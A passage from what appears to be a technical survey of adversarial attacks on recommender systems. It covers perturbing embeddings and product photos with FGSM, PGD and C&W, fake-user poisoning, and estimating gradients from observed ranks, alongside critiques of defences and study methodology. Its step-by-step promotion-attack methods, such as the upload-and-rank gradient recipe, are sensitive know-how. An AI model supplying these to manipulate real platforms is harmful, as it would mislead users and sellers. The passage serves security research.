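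### Changing the fewest features

The abstract of Du's thesis describes robustness as the minimal number of features that must change before the model mispredicts a preference. This measure belongs to a separate experiment, on recommenders that also use context such as the weekday or the city. The penalty again resembles that of C&W:

max(y · F + θ, 0)

Here F is the model's score, y is +1 or −1 depending on the original answer, and θ = 0.5 serves as κ. The attack first optimizes the embeddings of all the features it may change, which exclude the user and item IDs. It then restores the feature whose embedding moved least and repeats both steps until one or two altered features remain. Finally, it replaces each altered embedding with the nearest embedding of a real value. Unlike the L2 attack, this guarantees a valid input, such as one with "Tuesday" in place of "Monday".

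Carlini and Wagner use a similar elimination in the version of their attack that changes the fewest pixels. They drop the pixel that contributes least to the error, measured as its change multiplied by its gradient. When they instead dropped the pixel that changed least, the attack altered about 1.5 times as many pixels. Du's rule is closer to this second method, so the experiment may overstate how many features an attacker has to change.

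Du tested 200 examples from each of two datasets. On Frappe, a log of app use with eight context variables, changing two variables reversed 99% of the NFM model's predictions and 95.5% of the Wide&Deep model's. Random replacements reversed 15% and 25%, respectively. On a MovieLens dataset of tags, changing the tag reversed all of Wide&Deep's predictions, while random replacements reversed 30%. All these models had 128-dimensional embeddings.

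The 100% figure is weak evidence of fragility. The model predicts whether a user has attached a given tag to a given film, so replacing the tag changes the question, and the reversed answer may be correct. The random result fits this explanation, because about a third of the examples have the answer "yes", and almost any other tag would make the correct answer "no". Changing the weekday or the city can also change the right answer, though probably less often.

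### Similar attacks on interaction data

Few researchers have applied C&W to collaborative filtering. Deldjoo and colleagues classified 21 studies of attacks and defences in 2020. Thirteen used FGSM and two used C&W, one by Du and colleagues and one on product images. Of those two, only the study by Du and colleagues also used distillation as a defence.

A closely related objective appears in Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*. For each user who has not rated the promoted item t, the loss is

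max(log s_k − log s_t, −κ)

where k is the lowest item in the user's top-K list and the scores lie between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues add up these losses over users, multiply the sum by a constant and add the squared length of a fake user's list of ratings. This is the objective for several users from earlier in this section, with logarithms of the scores.

The logarithm helps the optimizer when the promoted item starts near the bottom of the ranking. If a sigmoid produces the score, its gradient almost vanishes at a score of 0.0001, but the gradient of its logarithm does not. The squared length keeps the fake ratings few or small, whereas in C&W it keeps an altered embedding close to the original. The fake ratings affect the ranking only after the platform retrains its model, so the attacker cannot obtain the gradient from a single pass through a fixed network.

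## Altering product images so that a classifier mislabels them

A seller without access to a platform's embeddings can still edit product photos. If the recommender takes its visual features from an image classifier, the seller can attack that classifier with FGSM, PGD or C&W. *TAaMR* (Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra, 2020) proposed such an attack. The attacker chooses a category that the platform seldom recommends, such as socks, and slightly alters its photos so that the classifier labels them as a popular category, such as running shoes. The recommender should then rank the socks more like running shoes.

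### From the photo to the preference score

The change in the pixels reaches the ranking in three steps:

1. The attacker uploads the altered photo.
2. A classifier that others have already trained processes it, and the platform keeps the output of one of the last layers as the feature vector f. With the ResNet50 network, f has 2,048 numbers.
3. VBPR computes its visual terms from f and adds them to the matrix factorization score.

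The classifier's label plays no part in the score. In ResNet50, a single linear layer turns f into the logit of each class c:

Z_c = w_c · f + b_c

The label and the VBPR score therefore both depend on f. The label switches from sandal to running shoe at the boundary in feature space where the running-shoe logit overtakes the sandal logit. The score is linear in f, so it changes in proportion to the change in f and does not jump at that boundary.

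An attack can fool the classifier every time and still do little to the ranking. Suppose one direction in feature space separates sandals from running shoes, with typical sandals at 0, typical running shoes at 10 and the classifier's boundary at 4. For a user who likes running shoes, VBPR adds 0.2 to a product's score for each unit along this direction. A sandal whose altered image reaches 4.1 is labeled a running shoe, but its score rises by only 0.82. A sandal moved to 9 gets the same label, and its score rises by 1.8, close to the 2 that a typical running shoe receives.

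*Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* (2023) criticizes TAaMR on similar grounds, arguing that changing an item's predicted category does not directly change its rank. Liu and Larson also distinguish TAaMR from attacks that target the ranking itself.

### How TAaMR works

For a chosen target class t, the attacker lowers the classifier's loss for that class, so the gradient step has a minus sign:

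x ← Clip(x − α · sign(∇L(x, t)))

FGSM alters a product image in one gradient step, and PGD takes several. In the code that Di Noia and colleagues released, the experimenter extracts features from the clean photos, generates recommendations and counts how often each category appears. The experimenter uses these counts to choose which category to attack and which to imitate. After the attack, the experimenter extracts the features again and generates new recommendations. Di Noia and colleagues tested FGSM and PGD on VBPR and on AMR, which is VBPR with adversarial training against changes to the features. On two fashion datasets, the recommendation lists changed while the photos still looked the same to people.

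Merra calls TAaMR a black-box attack because all the attacker needs to know about the recommender is which products are popular. It is still a white-box attack on the classifier, because FGSM and PGD both use the classifier's gradients.

*Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2023) describes TAaMR's aim as finding the smallest change, within a budget, that makes the classifier output the target class. This description fits C&W better than FGSM and PGD, which can alter an image well beyond what is needed to change its label.

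### The three-way comparison

In their 2020 image study, Anelli and colleagues added C&W and tested all three attacks on three datasets. For each dataset, they picked a category to promote and a target category that appeared about four times as often in the recommendations.

| Dataset | Users | Items | Interactions | Attacked category → target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Men | 24,379 | 7,371 | 89,020 | Sandals → running shoes |
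| Amazon Women | 16,668 | 2,981 | 54,473 | Jerseys and T-shirts → brassieres |
| Tradesy (second-hand goods) | 6,253 | 1,670 | 21,533 | Suits → trench coats |

The experiment excluded users and items with few interactions, using a threshold of 5 on Amazon Men and 10 on the other two datasets. It therefore left out new items, whose VBPR scores depend most on the photo, and may understate how much an attacker could help them.

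The three recommenders were VBPR, AMR and a factorization machine (FM), which can take any features as input. All used the 2,048 features from ResNet50. FGSM and PGD had L∞ limits (ε) of 4/255 and 8/255. PGD started from random noise and took 10 steps of ε/6. C&W minimized the L2 norm with κ = 0 and tried five values of c with up to 1,000 steps each, so it could use up to 5,000 gradients per photo, compared with 10 for PGD and one for FGSM.

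After each attack, Anelli and colleagues trained a new recommender on the altered photos. They assume an attacker who has full knowledge of the classifier, can read all the recommendation lists, and can replace photos on the platform's servers. A seller has less access than this but could upload altered photos of new products.

Merra also reads the printed CHR values as counts of items per list, and takes a CHR@20 of 1.3126 for suits to mean that every list of 20 contains at least one suit, but it means that lists contain 1.3 suits on average. The results below are for Amazon Men with the ordinary ResNet50. Feature loss is the mean squared change in the 2,048 features.

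| Attack | Photos given the target label | Feature loss (×10⁻³) | Sandals per 20 items, VBPR | Sandals per 20 items, AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.635 | 0.388 |
| FGSM, ε = 4/255 | 65% | 14.1 | 0.567 | 0.330 |
| FGSM, ε = 8/255 | 87% | 36.3 | 0.605 | 0.305 |
| PGD, ε = 4/255 | 97% | 36.9 | 1.094 | 0.806 |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 100% | 135.0 | 1.574 | 2.126 |
| C&W, κ = 0 | 89% | 20.5 | 0.597 | 0.361 |

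C&W fooled the classifier on 89% of the photos but did not increase the number of sandals recommended. PGD at the larger budget multiplied that number by 2.5 in VBPR and by 5.5 in AMR. In lists of 50, AMR then recommended 5.3 sandals, more than the 4.8 running shoes that the clean models had recommended on average.

Results for VBPR were similar on the other datasets. PGD at 8/255 raised the number of items from the attacked category from 0.438 to 1.446 per list on Amazon Women and from 0.411 to 1.698 on Tradesy. C&W changed it to 0.415 and 0.452, respectively. FGSM was ineffective on Amazon Women, but on Tradesy it raised the number of suits to 0.725 per list at the larger budget.

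The comparison between FGSM and PGD is fair because both used the same norm and the same ε. Iterating clearly helped the attacker here, whereas the embedding experiments had left this uncertain because the two attacks had different perturbation budgets.

Promoting the sandals hardly affected overall accuracy. The share of held-out purchases in VBPR's top 20 was 1.27% before the attack and 1.26% after PGD at 8/255, so a platform that monitored only accuracy would miss the attack.

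Anelli and colleagues also propose nCDCG, a version of nDCG that credits items of the attacked category. Under PGD at 8/255, it rose 2.7-fold for VBPR on Amazon Men, slightly more than the number of sandals did. They suggest that the sandals reached very high positions. But nCDCG also weights each item by its predicted score, so it can rise with the scores even if the positions stay the same.

### Why the factorization machine did not react

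The attacks barely affected FM. Even the most effective attack changed its CHR@20 by an average of only 8.66% across the datasets, compared with 127.02% for VBPR. Anelli and colleagues explain that the FM software they used was not designed for 2,048 continuous features.

The accuracy results suggest that this FM had learned almost nothing on Amazon Men. It placed 0.27% of held-out purchases in the top 20, the same rate expected from random lists of 20 drawn from the 7,371 items. Its lists also covered 7,367 of those items. Altering the photos can do little to lists that are already close to random, so the FM results are not evidence of robustness.

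### Why fooling the classifier was not enough

Anelli and colleagues conclude that an attack's success rate against the classifier does not predict its effect on recommendations, and that feature loss predicts it better. On Amazon Men, the feature loss was 135.0 for PGD at 8/255 and 20.5 for C&W. Because the loss is a squared quantity, PGD moved the features about 2.6 times as far as C&W did.

Much of this happens because C&W with κ = 0 stops at the class boundary, whereas PGD keeps lowering the loss for the target class until it runs out of steps.

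According to the study, PGD stops once it reaches the target label, which would leave its images near the decision boundary too. The feature losses make early stopping unlikely. PGD already fooled the classifier on 97% of the photos at ε = 4/255, so if it had stopped early, a larger ε would have moved the features little further. But doubling ε almost doubled the distance they moved, as expected if PGD completed all ten steps.

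Feature loss only partly explains how an attack changes recommendations. On Amazon Men, FGSM at 8/255 and PGD at 4/255 had almost the same feature loss (36.3 and 36.9), but VBPR recommended 0.605 sandals per list after FGSM and 1.094 after PGD. On Amazon Women, PGD at 4/255 moved the features only 14% further than C&W, yet it doubled the number of promoted items, while C&W slightly reduced it.

The direction in which the features move could explain these cases. Feature loss is the same for a change towards typical running shoes and a change of the same size in an irrelevant direction, but VBPR scores the two differently depending on the user's tastes. The effect on recommendations may depend on how far the features go past the boundary into the target class. The target class's logit minus the next highest logit would measure this without extra computation, since the classifier already produces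 the logits.

### What a higher confidence would test

A C&W attack with a larger κ would test this explanation. The target logit then has to lead by κ, and because the logits are linear in f, the features must end at least κ / ‖w_t − w_s‖ beyond the boundary between the target class t and the original class s. An experimenter could run C&W with κ at 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 and count the promoted sandals each time. If C&W was weak because it stopped at the boundary, the count should rise with κ and approach PGD's result when both attacks give the target class the same lead. If the count stays low, the cause must be something else, such as the different norm.

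The reverse experiment, stopping PGD at the first step that produces the target label, would be just as informative. PGD should then promote the sandals hardly any more than C&W does.

A fair comparison of the attacks would also require equally inconspicuous changes to the photos. Merra measures visible change with LPIPS, which compares two images using a neural network adjusted to human judgments. Multiplied by 100, the average change on Amazon Men was 0.23 for C&W, 0.69 for PGD and 1.71 for FGSM, with PGD and FGSM both at 8/255. On Amazon Women the values were 0.27, 1.11 and 2.85. C&W altered the photos much less visibly than PGD, so an attacker could raise its confidence parameter κ before the changes became as visible as PGD's. FGSM made the most visible changes and was far less effective than PGD.

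The 89% success rate may also understate C&W's effectiveness. As in Du's experiments, some attacks may have failed because the search tried only five values of c, all too small. It is unclear where the search started, because the study gives 0.01 but the code page for the companion study by Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues (2020), *Assessing Perceptual and Recommendation Mutation of Adversarially-Poisoned Visual Recommenders*, gives "10e-2", which is 0.1. Rounding could also have caused failures if the saved files store whole-number colour values, because it can push a photo that lies exactly on the boundary back to its old label.

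### Why AMR was not safer than VBPR

AMR's adversarial training did not protect it. PGD at 8/255 multiplied the number of promoted items by 5.5 on Amazon Men and 4.4 on Tradesy, a larger increase than for VBPR on both datasets. Merra attributes this to AMR training against changes to the features, while the attacker changes the pixels.

But the pixels affect AMR only through the features, so the mismatch must be in the size, direction or timing of the feature changes. Timing may matter most. AMR learns to keep its rankings stable when someone perturbs the features it was trained on. In this experiment, the training data includes the altered photos, so AMR learns to give stable scores around the false features.

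On Amazon Women, the attacks' effect on AMR's recommendations did not follow their success rate or feature loss. In Merra's figures, which differ slightly from those in the 2020 study, AMR recommended 0.99 items of the attacked category without an attack, 1.42 under FGSM at 4/255, 1.27 under PGD at 4/255 and 1.38 under C&W. FGSM had the greatest effect, although it changed the label of only 18% of the photos and changed the features least.

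### Recommenders that use the photo differently

The extended study, *A Study of Defensive Methods to Protect Visual Recommendation Against Adversarial Manipulation* (Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2021), is also a chapter of Merra's thesis. The thesis adds two recommenders and uses only ε = 4/255 for the main comparison.

Attentive collaborative filtering (ACF) uses ResNet50's feature maps, which describe 49 regions of the photo separately, and learns which regions and which past purchases matter to each user. The attacks changed its CHR@20 by only 0.79% on average. Merra suggests that ACF is naturally robust because its scores also depend on the other items in the user's history.

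The feature losses raise a doubt about this conclusion. ResNet50 computes its 2,048 features by averaging the maps over the 49 regions, and averaging cannot increase a mean squared change. Yet Merra reports a loss of 36.9 for the averages and 9.3 for the maps under the same PGD attack on Amazon Men. The two losses must have been measured on different scales or different images, and if the images differed, the attack on ACF may have been weaker.

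The other addition, DVBPR, trains its own image network together with the recommender. Merra attacked ResNet50 and passed the altered photos to DVBPR, so the attack had to transfer from one network to the other to succeed. Across three attacks and three datasets, the change in the number of promoted items ranged from a 20% drop to a 16% rise. PGD lowered the number on every dataset, and C&W produced the largest rise, on Amazon Women. A κ of 0 is a poor choice for such a test, since Carlini and Wagner use high-confidence examples to fool a second network.

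### Classifiers trained to resist attacks

Anelli and colleagues repeated the comparison with two ResNet50 networks that others had trained on adversarial images. One had standard adversarial training against PGD at 4/255, and the other had free adversarial training, a faster method that uses the same gradient computation to update both the network and the perturbation.

Both adversarially trained networks resisted the label attacks well, and their features changed very little. On Amazon Men, PGD at 8/255 changed 24% of the labels with standard adversarial training and 21% with free adversarial training, and the feature loss fell from 135.0 to below 0.3. FGSM was almost exactly as effective as PGD.

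C&W fooled these networks most often, in 48% and 42% of cases, with feature losses of 2.8 and 1.9. Anelli and colleagues call it the best attack against the defences. But C&W could change an image as much as necessary, while FGSM and PGD had to stay within ε, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

In VBPR, the number of promoted items nevertheless rose under every attack, by similar amounts:

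| Dataset and classifier training | Labels changed by PGD, ε = 8/255 | Labels changed by C&W | Promoted items per 20, no attack | Range over the five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Men, standard | 24% | 48% | 0.303 | 0.588–0.665 |
| Amazon Men, free | 21% | 42% | 0.370 | 0.560–0.644 |
| Amazon Women, standard | 4% | 6% | 0.511 | 0.603–0.641 |
| Amazon Women, free | 0% | 6% | 0.342 | 0.573–0.631 |
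| Tradesy, standard | 47% | 80% | 0.297 | 0.443–0.506 |
| Tradesy, free | 47% | 63% | 0.311 | 0.487–0.564 |

Anelli and colleagues conclude that a robust classifier does not protect the recommender, even when few attacks on the classifier succeed. This is hard to accept given their own explanation of the undefended results. On Amazon Women with free adversarial training, FGSM at 4/255 changed no labels, yet the number of promoted items rose by 78%. The feature loss was 0.0094, so the features moved less than a hundredth as far as under PGD at 8/255 on the ordinary network. The robust networks may produce features on a smaller scale, but that is unlikely to explain a more than hundredfold difference.

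### Whether the attacks caused the rise

Retraining is another possible cause, because each figure comes from a newly trained recommender, and two training runs on the same data can produce different lists. Neither the 2020 study nor the thesis reports repeated runs or random seeds. Merra marks many differences as statistically significant, but a test across users only shows that two trained models differ, not whether the attack or the retraining caused the difference. With 24,379 users, even a small difference between runs would be statistically significant.

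Chance alone does not explain the pattern either. In all six rows of the table, the clean model has fewer promoted items than any of the five attacked models. If the six models in a row differed only by chance, the clean one would have the fewest in one row out of six on average, and in all six rows about once in 47,000 experiments. The five attacked models also have similar counts, although C&W moved the features much further than the other attacks. The clean models seem to have differed in some systematic way.

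The overall results on Amazon Men point the same way. Recall is the share of held-out purchases in the top 20, and coverage is the number of different items in all the lists together. Each cell gives the clean model first, then PGD at 8/255, then C&W:

| Recommender and classifier training | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| VBPR, ordinary | 1.27%, 1.26%, 1.32% | 1,954, 1,951, 1,925 |
| VBPR, standard adversarial | 1.93%, 1.29%, 1.24% | 1,826, 1,990, 1,956 |
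| VBPR, free adversarial | 2.36%, 1.29%, 1.23% | 1,184, 1,900, 1,992 |
| AMR, ordinary | 3.30%, 3.16%, 3.33% | 1,586, 1,716, 1,488 |
| AMR, standard adversarial | 3.12%, 3.32%, 3.27% | 224, 1,496, 1,429 |
| AMR, free adversarial | 3.17%, 3.31%, 3.25% | 402, 1,420, 1,425 |

With the ordinary classifier, the clean and attacked models are similar. With the robust classifiers, the attacked models still resemble these, but the clean ones differ. Tiny changes to the photos of one category are very unlikely to make AMR recommend 1,496 different items instead of 224. Anelli and colleagues suggest that adversarial images add randomness and help rarely recommended products, but the same images did not have this effect with the ordinary classifier, where PGD changed the features far more. A difference in the number of training rounds or in how the features were prepared would be a simpler explanation.

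AMR's contradictory results also come from differences between the clean baselines. On Amazon Men, every attack on the model with standard adversarial training lowered the number of sandals per list, from 0.492 to between 0.429 and 0.444. With free adversarial training, every attack raised it, from 0.107 to between 0.394 and 0.438. The counts after the attacks are almost the same in both cases, but the clean model with free adversarial training recommended only 402 different items, so few sandals could appear in its lists.

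Adversarial training looks much more effective when the attacked models are compared with each other, which avoids the doubtful baselines. Under PGD at 8/255 on Amazon Men, VBPR recommended 1.57 sandals per list with the ordinary classifier, 0.62 with standard adversarial training and 0.61 with free adversarial training. For AMR the numbers were 2.13, 0.43 and 0.39. Merra later wrote that the defences partially reduced the impact of the attacks, a milder verdict than the "inefficacy" in the title of the 2020 study.

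A control with no perturbation would show whether the attacks caused the rise in sandal recommendations with the defended classifier. The experimenter would put the clean photos through the whole attack procedure with ε = 0, including saving the files and extracting the features again, and then train each recommender with several random seeds. If these models also recommended about 0.6 sandals per list, the attacks did not cause the rise. The control would also show how much of the small differences with the ordinary classifier, such as VBPR's fall from 0.635 to 0.597 under C&W, is noise. PGD's effect with the ordinary classifier is unlikely to be noise, because it is large on all three datasets and grows with ε.

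## Altering images and features to raise an item's rank

Altering a product photo so that the classifier mislabels it raises the product's score only if users happen to like features typical of the target class. An attacker can instead replace the classifier's loss with a ranking loss and follow the gradient of the preference score.

In the sandal example, moving the photo's features towards running shoes added 0.2 to the score per unit. Suppose moving them towards dark colours, at right angles to the first direction, adds 0.5 per unit for the same user and doesn't affect the label. If the attacker can move the features by 5 units, a mislabelling attack adds 1.0 to the score, while moving along the score's gradient, (0.2, 0.5), adds 2.7.

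A classifier has one boundary between two classes, but an item needs a different score to enter each user's top-K list, so the attacker needs a rule for combining users. Liu and Larson add up the item's preference scores over all users. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Band Together*, average this quantity instead:

σ(s_ui − s_uK)

Here s_uK is the score of the item ranked K-th for user u. The value is close to 1 if item i is well inside the list and close to 0 if it is far below it, so the average roughly tracks the share of users who see the item.

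The sum of scores and the promotion loss can favour different photos. Suppose an item is 1 point short of the top K for Anna and 6 points short for Ben. Photo A adds 1.2 points for Anna only, and photo B adds 4 points for Ben only. The sum of scores favours photo B, which leaves the item outside both users' top K. The sigmoids add up to 0.55 for photo A and 0.39 for photo B, so the promotion loss favours photo A, which puts the item in Anna's top K.

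An attacker may also want to rank several items in a particular order. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (2021) expresses the desired order as a triplet-style loss and optimizes it with gradient methods such as PGD.

### Three attacks for three levels of knowledge

Liu and Larson designed one attack for each of their three levels of attacker knowledge. The insider attack, INSA, needs the user embeddings. For VBPR, it changes the photo x by δ to maximize

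Σ_u θ_u · (E Φ(x + δ))

where Φ is the image network that computes the features. The expert attack, EXPA, needs only Φ and a "hook", an item that sells well. It minimizes the distance between the features of the altered photo and those of the hook's photo. The semantic attack, SEMA, uses no gradients. In the version they tested, the attacker pastes a picture of the hook into the product photo, with a caption suggesting that the two go together. The hooks were a pair of Levi's 501 jeans on Amazon Men and a grey coat on Tradesy.

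The experiment used 1,000 items from each dataset that no user had interacted with. BPR-MF picked 1,000 candidates for each of about 34,000 users. Liu and Larson added one held-out purchase and one of the new items, and a visual recommender ranked all 1,002. Besides VBPR and DVBPR, they tested AlexRank, which scores a product by how close its photo's features are to those of the user's past purchases. INSA and EXPA had an L∞ limit of 32 on the scale of 0 to 255, which can leave visible noise. The table gives the share of users who had the new item in their top five:

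| Dataset and recommender | Original photo | SEMA | EXPA | INSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Men, AlexRank | 0.11% | 0.17% | 0.36% | 82.96% |
| Amazon Men, VBPR | 0.17% | 0.27% | 1.50% | 26.78% |
| Amazon Men, DVBPR | 0.10% | 1.81% | 6.46% | 72.11% |
| Tradesy, AlexRank | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0.02% | 93.99% |
| Tradesy, VBPR | 0.22% | 0.48% | 0.48% | 7.83% |
| Tradesy, DVBPR | 0.11% | 0.05% | 3.84% | 27.11% |

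Random ordering would put an item in the top five for 0.5% of users. Attacks with access to the user embeddings do far better than this, but those open to an outsider often do little better than chance. EXPA's 1.5% on VBPR still amounts to about 510 users for one altered photo. All these figures assume that the new item is always among the candidates. Liu and Larson argue that platforms do insert some new items to start collecting interactions.

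AlexRank's extreme result probably arises because INSA moves the photo's features towards the centre of everything that users have bought. If purchases are scattered independently around that centre, their average squared distance from it is half the average squared distance between two ordinary items. A photo at the centre therefore ranks above most real products for nearly every user.

On Tradesy, INSA lowered the new items' average VBPR score by 0.79 but raised their hit ratio from 0.22% to 7.83%, which shows how loosely average scores and list positions are connected. Liu and Larson point out that merchants benefit from rank, not from the score. But INSA's objective is the sum of the scores, so in this case it promoted the items without improving the quantity it was designed to increase.

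### How much the budget and the loss matter

Liu and Larson tested different values of the limit ε on a subset of 100 items. On Amazon Men, INSA reached 29.3% of VBPR's users at ε = 4 and 36.0% at ε = 32. For DVBPR, the figure rose from 0.5% to 70.4%. VBPR may have a ceiling because a change that raises an item's total score across users lowers its score for users with opposing tastes, and a larger change lowers it further. Liu and Larson's version of VBPR also omits the term β′ · f, through which one change could raise the score for every user.

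The printed algorithm makes the results for small values of ε hard to interpret. It clips the change made in each iteration to ε, then adds it to a photo that earlier iterations have already altered, so the total change could exceed ε. If the released code works the same way, the results for ε = 4 overstate what a change of 4 can achieve.

Liu and Larson also compared their attacks with mislabelling, using FGSM and 20 steps of PGD to give the photos the label of the most popular class. On VBPR with Amazon Men, FGSM raised the hit ratio by 0.14 percentage points and PGD lowered it by 0.11, while INSA raised it by 26.61. This comparison favours INSA because only INSA used the user embeddings. EXPA is a fairer match, but on VBPR with Tradesy it raised the hit ratio by 0.26 points, less than the 1.83 points for FGSM. EXPA depends heavily on its hook, and the grey coat itself seldom reached the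 top five.

Adversarial training against changes to the model's internal values did not stop INSA. On Amazon Men, the attack reached 74.8% of users of AMR, which is trained this way, almost three times the share it reached with VBPR. JPEG compression and coarser colours also did little, lowering INSA's hit ratio to that of clean photos in only one of 12 cases across three recommenders and two datasets. Matching clean photos is a stricter standard than the one in Wang and colleagues' video experiment, where ordinary platform processing removed almost all of the attack's effect.

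### Reaching one chosen neighbour

EXPA took 5,000 iterations to bring a photo close to its hook. Normann's (2020) master's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Image-Based Recommendation Systems using Deep Neural Networks*, tested the three classic attacks on a similar task. The recommender finds the items whose images are most similar to a given item's. The attacker chooses a pair of items and alters an image so that one ranks in the top three for the other.

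Normann's code repository gives these success rates at ε = 0.05:

| Model | FGSM | PGD, 128 steps | C&W, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.07% | 98.32% | 99.70% |
| Adversarial training | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.30% |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 0.00% | 14.89% | 32.80% |

FGSM's failure is surprising because it is quite good at changing labels. In Anelli and colleagues' image study, it made the classifier assign the chosen label to 87% of men's sandals at a budget of 8/255. Normann's budget was larger, at nearly 13/255, if ε there limits each pixel on a scale of 0 to 1. The difference in results is probably due to the task. An image crosses a class boundary once its features move far enough in one direction, but to become one of an item's three nearest neighbours, it has to match that item's features in nearly every direction, and FGSM takes only one step, so it cannot correct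 its errors.

The gap between PGD and C&W is much weaker evidence of a difference between the attacks. C&W had almost eight times as many steps, and the repository's sample command sets an ε for it, so it was not searching freely for the smallest change. A fair test would give PGD 1,000 steps too. The repository's description omits the dataset, the norm and the number of trials. If the smallest entry, 0.03%, is a simple share of successful attempts, there were at least about 2,900 attempts, since one success in fewer would round to a higher figure. The 1.4-point gap is then unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still come entirely from the extra steps.

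### Estimating the gradient from observed ranks

An outside seller doesn't have the user embeddings or the recommender's gradients. Cohen and colleagues showed how a seller can estimate the missing information by uploading photos and watching the ranking. Their attack assumes that the platform computes image features with a public network, here ResNet50, so the attacker only has to estimate how the 2,048 features affect the score.

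Each step of the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker makes 32 or 64 copies of the photo with tiny random changes and computes their features with ResNet50.
2. The attacker uploads each copy and records the item's score or rank for one user account.
3. A system of linear equations gives a feature gradient that would explain the recorded changes.
4. The attacker multiplies this gradient by the image network's own gradient and changes every pixel by one brightness level, according to the sign of the result.

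Suppose there are only two features. The first copy changes them by (0.2, 0.1) and the score by 0.5, and the second changes them by (0.1, −0.1) and the score by 0.4. The only gradient that fits both is (3, −1). If the attacker had uploaded only the first copy, many gradients would fit, and the method would choose the shortest, (2, 1). This has the wrong sign for the second feature, but moving the features in its direction would still raise the score.

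Most platforms show rankings, not scores, so Cohen and colleagues replace the score with 1 − r/N, where r is the item's rank among N items. This assumes that the copies' scores are evenly spread over a narrow range. The range does not matter, because the equations use only differences and the final step uses only signs. If the platform shows just the top 1% of items, the attacker adds a product to a copied account's history to make the promoted item visible there, then corrects the estimate to account for the added product.

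They attacked VBPR and DeepStyle, which also uses product categories, on Amazon's clothing and electronics data. Each test had 100 random pairs of a user and an item, and the attacker knew the user's purchase history well enough to copy it into a new account. With 20 steps, no pixel value changed by more than 20. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the item reached the user's top 20:

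| Data and recommender | White-box | Scores visible | Full ranking visible | Top 1% visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, VBPR | 91 | 58 | 53 | 23 |
| Clothing, DeepStyle | 83 | 52 | 54 | 10 |
| Electronics, VBPR | 60 | 27 | 27 | 50 |
| Electronics, DeepStyle | 66 | 29 | 29 | 20 |

The attack worked almost as well when the attacker saw ranks instead of scores. It also worked where photos added little to the recommender's accuracy. In electronics, photos improved VBPR's accuracy over BPR-MF by only 2% (compared with 23% in clothing), yet the attack still succeeded in more than a quarter of cases. When only the top 1% was visible, the success rate against VBPR on electronics was 50%. This is odd because the attacker did better with less information, and with 100 pairs, a gap of 23 points is too large to put down to chance.

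These percentages are not comparable with INSA's, because Cohen and colleagues tuned each photo to one user, whereas INSA used one photo for everyone. Cohen and colleagues also tried to reach the general population through 200 fake accounts. Adjusting the photo for one account at a time failed, because a step that raised the item's score for one account lowered it for many others. Concentrating on accounts for which the item already scored fairly highly worked better. With only the top 1% visible, this attack put the item in the lists of about 1.6% of users.

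Replacing an item's photo with that of the most popular item in its category raised the item by thousands of places on average but left the hit ratio close to zero.

The attack's main practical drawback is the number of uploads it needs. The results in the table took 640 per item, from 32 copies at each of 20 steps, and the platform would have to recompute its ranking after every upload. Using fewer copies per step can reduce the total. On clothing, the attacker could reach a hit ratio of about 50% with 64 copies at each of 8 steps (512 uploads) or 16 copies at each of 15 steps (240 uploads), though the second option alters the photo more.

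The attack failed when it used 2,048 copies, enough to determine the gradient fully. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. VBPR's score is linear in the features, so exact scores would give the exact gradient. The failure probably comes from converting ranks to scores, which introduces small errors that a full system of equations can magnify.

### One step and ten steps on image and text features

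Xian and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of FGSM and PGD under a ranking loss. They use an evasion attack, altering the image and text features of items in a trained recommender without retraining it. The experiment is a stress test because the attacker has full access to the model and changes stored features rather than pixels.

Each change has an L2 norm of at most ε, which is 10% of the feature vector's length. FGSM takes one step, and PGD takes ten steps of 0.125ε, which add up to 1.25ε before projection. Both attacks maximize the same promotion loss within this limit, so neither has the advantage of a larger budget or a different objective.

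The victims are VBPR, extended to use text, and MMGCN, a graph network that processes images and text in separate graphs. For each of three Amazon datasets, Xian and colleagues chose 100 items with only five interactions and attacked them one at a time. The hit ratio is the share of users who have the attacked item in their top 50:

| Dataset and model | Before | FGSM | PGD | PGD's gain ÷ FGSM's gain |
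|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby, VBPR | 0.667% | 3.865% | 4.111% | 1.1 |
| Baby, MMGCN | 0.622% | 1.747% | 3.399% | 2.5 |
| Sports, VBPR | 0.025% | 6.547% | 7.253% | 1.1 |
| Sports, MMGCN | 0.024% | 0.266% | 0.572% | 2.3 |
| Clothing, VBPR | 0.036% | 1.335% | 1.419% | 1.1 |
| Clothing, MMGCN | 0.014% | 1.886% | 9.035% | 4.8 |

Xian and colleagues emphasize the relative increase, which reaches 64,019% for PGD on MMGCN with Clothing, mainly because the starting value is close to zero. The gain in percentage points is easier to interpret, and 9% of the users in Clothing is still more than 3,500 people.

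PGD's repeated steps increased FGSM's gain by 6% to 11% on VBPR and more than doubled it on MMGCN. The paper doesn't explain this difference, but it plausibly comes from the models' structures. In standard VBPR, an item's score is linear in its features, so the gradient of each user's score is constant. Only the users' weights in the promotion loss change as the features move, so PGD has little to correct. MMGCN passes the features through two graph layers with non-linear functions between them, so its gradient can change direction as the features move. When it does, a single long step goes partly in the wrong direction.

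The results for smaller budgets fit this account. If FGSM takes an L2-scaled step, a larger budget only moves it further along the same straight line. On Baby, budgets of 2.5%, 5%, 7.5% and 10% gave hit ratios of 1.03%, 1.64%, 2.59% and 3.87% for VBPR, so each increase helped more than the last. For MMGCN they were 1.13%, 1.57%, 1.72% and 1.75%, with the last increase adding only 0.03 percentage points. MMGCN's gains also slowed on the other two datasets, though only slightly on Sports.

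The sigmoid's weighting of users is another possible explanation. It gives most weight to users for whom the item is close to the top 50. If MMGCN's scores are more spread out, a few users may dominate the first gradient, and PGD would gain by including other users in later steps. Xian and colleagues also describe VBPR as "MLP-based", and if their version contains a non-linear layer, its score is only approximately linear. Measuring how far each model's scores depart from the linear prediction at the full budget would help to distinguish between these explanations.

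### Training against promotion with images and text

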